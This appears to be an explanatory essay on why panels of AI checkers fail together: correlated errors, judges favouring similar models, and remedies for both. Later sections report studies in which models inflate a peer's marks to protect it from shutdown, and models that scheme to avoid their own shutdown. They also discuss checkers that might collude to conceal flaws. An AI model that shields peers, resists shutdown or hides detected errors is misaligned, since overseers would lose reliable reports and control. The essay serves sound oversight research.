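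The correlation *r* measures how closely their misses coincide. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the checkers always miss the same errors. If each checker misses a share *p* of errors, the share that both miss is:

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, the chance that both checkers miss an error is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent. An error that gets past the first checker has a 55 percent chance of getting past the second.

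Adding more checkers of the same kind helps even less. If the checkers always succeed or fail together on half of all errors and work independently on the other half, their correlation is also 0.5. Two checkers then miss 5.5 percent of errors and three miss 5.05 percent, but even a hundred would miss 5 percent, because they all fail together on those errors.

Statisticians also express the problem as the number of independent checkers that a panel is equivalent to. For a panel of *k* checkers whose errors have a correlation of *r*, that number is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With a correlation of 0.5, ten checkers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/*r*, or two.

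### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from the same specification, and the computer runs every version and takes the majority answer. Airbus used a related design on the A310, where two different programs controlled the wing flaps and the system disconnected if they disagreed.

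The method's expected reliability depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

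The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was right in 99 percent of cases. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with 99 percent confidence.

Students at both universities made the same mistakes, so a shared teacher cannot explain the result. For instance, more than one program tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, but overlooked one of the two angles that indicate a straight line, 0 and 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody.

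Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. A better defence of the method is that separate versions can be useful without failing independently, and the experiment's figures support this. On average, a single program failed about 700 times in the million cases, while two programs picked at random failed together about 13 times. The two failed together roughly 36 times as often as independence would predict, but still less than one-fiftieth as often as a single program failed. Some pairs did much worse than average, including one that failed together 325 times.

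Knight and Leveson warned that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, but they did not claim it was useless. They also warned that their result came from one small program and might not apply to others. Butler and Finelli raise a more lasting difficulty in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. When failures must be extremely rare, no feasible experiment can confirm that versions fail independently, because joint failures would take too long to appear.

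Cost used to limit the method, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so cheap that people are experimenting with many versions again. But if one model writes all the versions, they may share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### How alike the errors of language models are

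*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice. In a second set, which had 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did accurate models from different companies.

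Studies from 2026 measured how shared errors affect panels of models that judge other work. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli scored their answers against the majority label from a hundred people who had already labelled each pair. The nine models together were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model.

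When all nine models on the panel agreed, they were wrong in 9.1 percent of cases, whereas independent judges would have been wrong in about 0.02 percent of unanimous verdicts. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. By a rough estimate, panels of ten people were worth four to six independent judges.

Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with most people is not always wrong. But Kohli found much the same overlap when the models had to choose the better of two answers and the correct one was known.

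The models in Kohli's panel, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the most capable. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models, again by asking them which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, although they come from three companies. By the formula above, two judges with that correlation that are each wrong 8 percent of the time would both be wrong in 4.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent if their errors were independent.

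Mistakes in the answer key might explain part of this overlap. If 3 percent of the key's answers were wrong, three excellent judges would appear to fail together on all of those questions. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key hardly changed the correlation, but they report this check for ten weaker models, which make many more errors. They do not claim to know why the strongest models make such similar errors.

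*SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check product descriptions for online shops. Its panel of 21 judges, which combined different models and prompts, was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but it did better than any single member.

| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
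| Three frontier models from three companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| The same six plus five smaller models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

How much a panel helps also depends on how many members must object to raise an alarm. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. Their majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5 percent, but at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. A system that investigates every objection could therefore catch errors that a majority vote would miss, but somebody would have to sort the correct objections from many false alarms.

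All these tests use short questions with known answers. An AI checker that reads an agent's log has a different task, and its errors may overlap with other models' errors more or less than in these tests.

### Judges that favour models like themselves

A model that judges another model's answers without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it marks a wrong answer as right when it has made the same mistake, and a right answer as wrong when it lacks the knowledge needed to answer correctly. Kim and colleagues found that judges consequently overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

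Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that the bias extends beyond a judge's own model family. They measured similarity by how often two models give the same answer, beyond the agreement expected from their accuracy. The nine judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Accuracy explained part of this, because more accurate models were also more similar to the judges, but a clear link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

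In one case, a large Qwen model acting as judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even across developers. People are likely to rely more on AI checkers as models improve, because the remaining mistakes become harder for people to find. If the trend continues, those checkers will become less independent of the models they check.

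### Shared blindness and collusion

Two checkers can miss the same error without any contact or common purpose. In collusion, at least one checker detects the error and conceals it. An experimenter can tell the two apart by planting a known fault and varying only the consequences for the model responsible. A colluding checker reports the fault less often when the report would harm the other model, whereas a checker that can't detect the fault misses it either way.

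Shared blind spots and collusion also need different remedies. A checker with different training may notice a problem the first one missed, but it could still agree not to report it. Cutting off communication makes such agreements harder but doesn't help checkers notice problems they would otherwise miss.

Eric Drexler, who has written on AI at the University of Oxford, argues that collusion among even superintelligent systems "can readily be avoided". He reasons that collusion depends on conditions that designers can remove, such as private channels, repeated dealings and similar goals. He recommends replacing single, opaque agents with what he calls open agencies, in which some AI systems would propose plans, others would criticise or carry them out, and people would guide the process.

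The argument is strongest when many different systems can each expose a problem, because one report is enough, as in Tirole's model. Suppose ten systems check a plan with a hidden flaw, and each has an 80 percent chance of concealing it. All ten stay silent only 11 percent of the time if they decide independently, but 80 percent of the time if they are copies of one model and always decide alike. Preventing collusion therefore depends on diversity too, and the measurements of shared errors suggest that diversity is hard to obtain.

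One objection to Drexler is that dividing an AI system into parts makes each part too weak to be useful, or leaves one part so capable that it is as dangerous as the whole. Drexler replies that his argument about collusion does not assume that the parts have limited intelligence. Another objection is that very capable systems might predict one another's choices well enough to cooperate without exchanging messages. Nobody can yet test this on systems far more capable than people. But the attack on Hugging Face showed that designers cannot be sure of keeping even existing agents apart.

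### Rival AI systems as watchdogs

In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, the physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin argues that soon only AI systems will be fast enough to catch other AI systems cheating, so people should make them compete and report on each other. Each would need a lasting identity tied to a place in the physical world, which others could check like a driving licence. Brin wants the systems to hold each other accountable instead of being ruled by a central agency, much as Madison wanted ambition to counteract ambition.

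A lasting identity would make it harder for an agent to approve its own requests under another name, and would let others remember who had cheated. But it would not make agents' judgements independent, since two copies of one model could each have a valid licence and still miss the same errors.

Rivalry also needs somebody to decide who is right. Imagining the Digital Future's *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities* (2026) makes a similar case for accountability among AI systems, using examples of competition among lawyers, businesses and scientists. But lawyers argue before a judge, and scientists can appeal to experiments. If two AI systems accuse each other of cheating and no person can follow the evidence, competition alone will not settle the dispute. Rewarding accusations could also encourage false ones, and rivals competing for a prize may gain more by agreeing to share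 it.

### Do models shield one another?

Researchers at two Californian universities published a direct test in 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that they had seven models assess another AI system or manage its files, where doing the job properly would lead to that system's shutdown. All seven protected it to some extent without being asked, for example by giving it better marks than it deserved, and the effect was stronger where the two had worked well together before.

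The wording of such tests can affect the result. Google DeepMind found that models schemed to avoid their own shutdown mostly when the instructions stressed how important their goal was. Dawn Song, who led the Californian research, told Kahn that her team's instructions did not do this. Her team does not know what causes the behaviour. Possible explanations include role-playing and applying the idea of avoiding harm too broadly.

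A later replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, found the same tendency in five models, though the size of the effect sometimes differed considerably from the original. When the replication replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would be fired after a bad assessment, the models protected the human about as much. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems, but an overseer that spares colleagues out of sympathy is still unreliable. Crozier's foremen sided with their workers for similarly ordinary reasons.

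Both studies used invented workplaces, so they cannot show how often this happens in real ones. They do give designers another reason not to tell a checker whose work it is assessing. Designers could also withhold how well the checker has cooperated with whoever produced the work, and what will happen if the work gets a bad mark.

### Which remedies have evidence

Using models from different developers makes checkers' errors more independent in some cases. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a checker from a new family helped more than adding one with a new prompt. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies. A developer would do better to measure how much two checkers' errors overlap than to infer it from which companies made them.

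Mixing models of different strength reduced the overlap more. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and smaller ones whose weights anyone can download. But the smaller models made more mistakes. The mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three frontier models from different companies on one set of questions (91.5 against 93.3 percent) and more accurate on another set, about safety (71.3 against 68.0 percent).

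There is little evidence that training checkers on different data makes them fail independently, partly because developers rarely disclose what they train on. Other changes have had modest results. Goel and colleagues found signs that using a different architecture may not be enough, and Hossain and colleagues gained little from repeating a model's final training with a different random start. Kohli leaves open whether specialised training would help.

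Giving a checker different information is more promising in principle. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues for adding a check that uses another kind of evidence. It finds that such a check helps mostly in close votes, so an average over all cases can hide its value. It cites a system that runs a logic solver when five language models split three to two. A solver does not reason the way the models do, but it can check only claims that someone can state in formal logic. A system that runs it only after a disagreement will also miss errors on which all the models agree.

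Human spot checks can find some of those errors. Kim and colleagues recommend using known answers to correct for each judge's bias towards each model. Hossain and colleagues propose that people label a small set of examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. The sample has to include cases where the models all agreed, because nobody would otherwise check them.

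Suppose people check 200 random decisions on which all the AI checkers agreed, and find 10 wrong. The true error rate is probably between 2 and 9 percent. If they find none wrong, the rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent. This precision may be good enough for sorting product descriptions, but it is far too low for an error that could cause a catastrophe the first time the checkers miss it.
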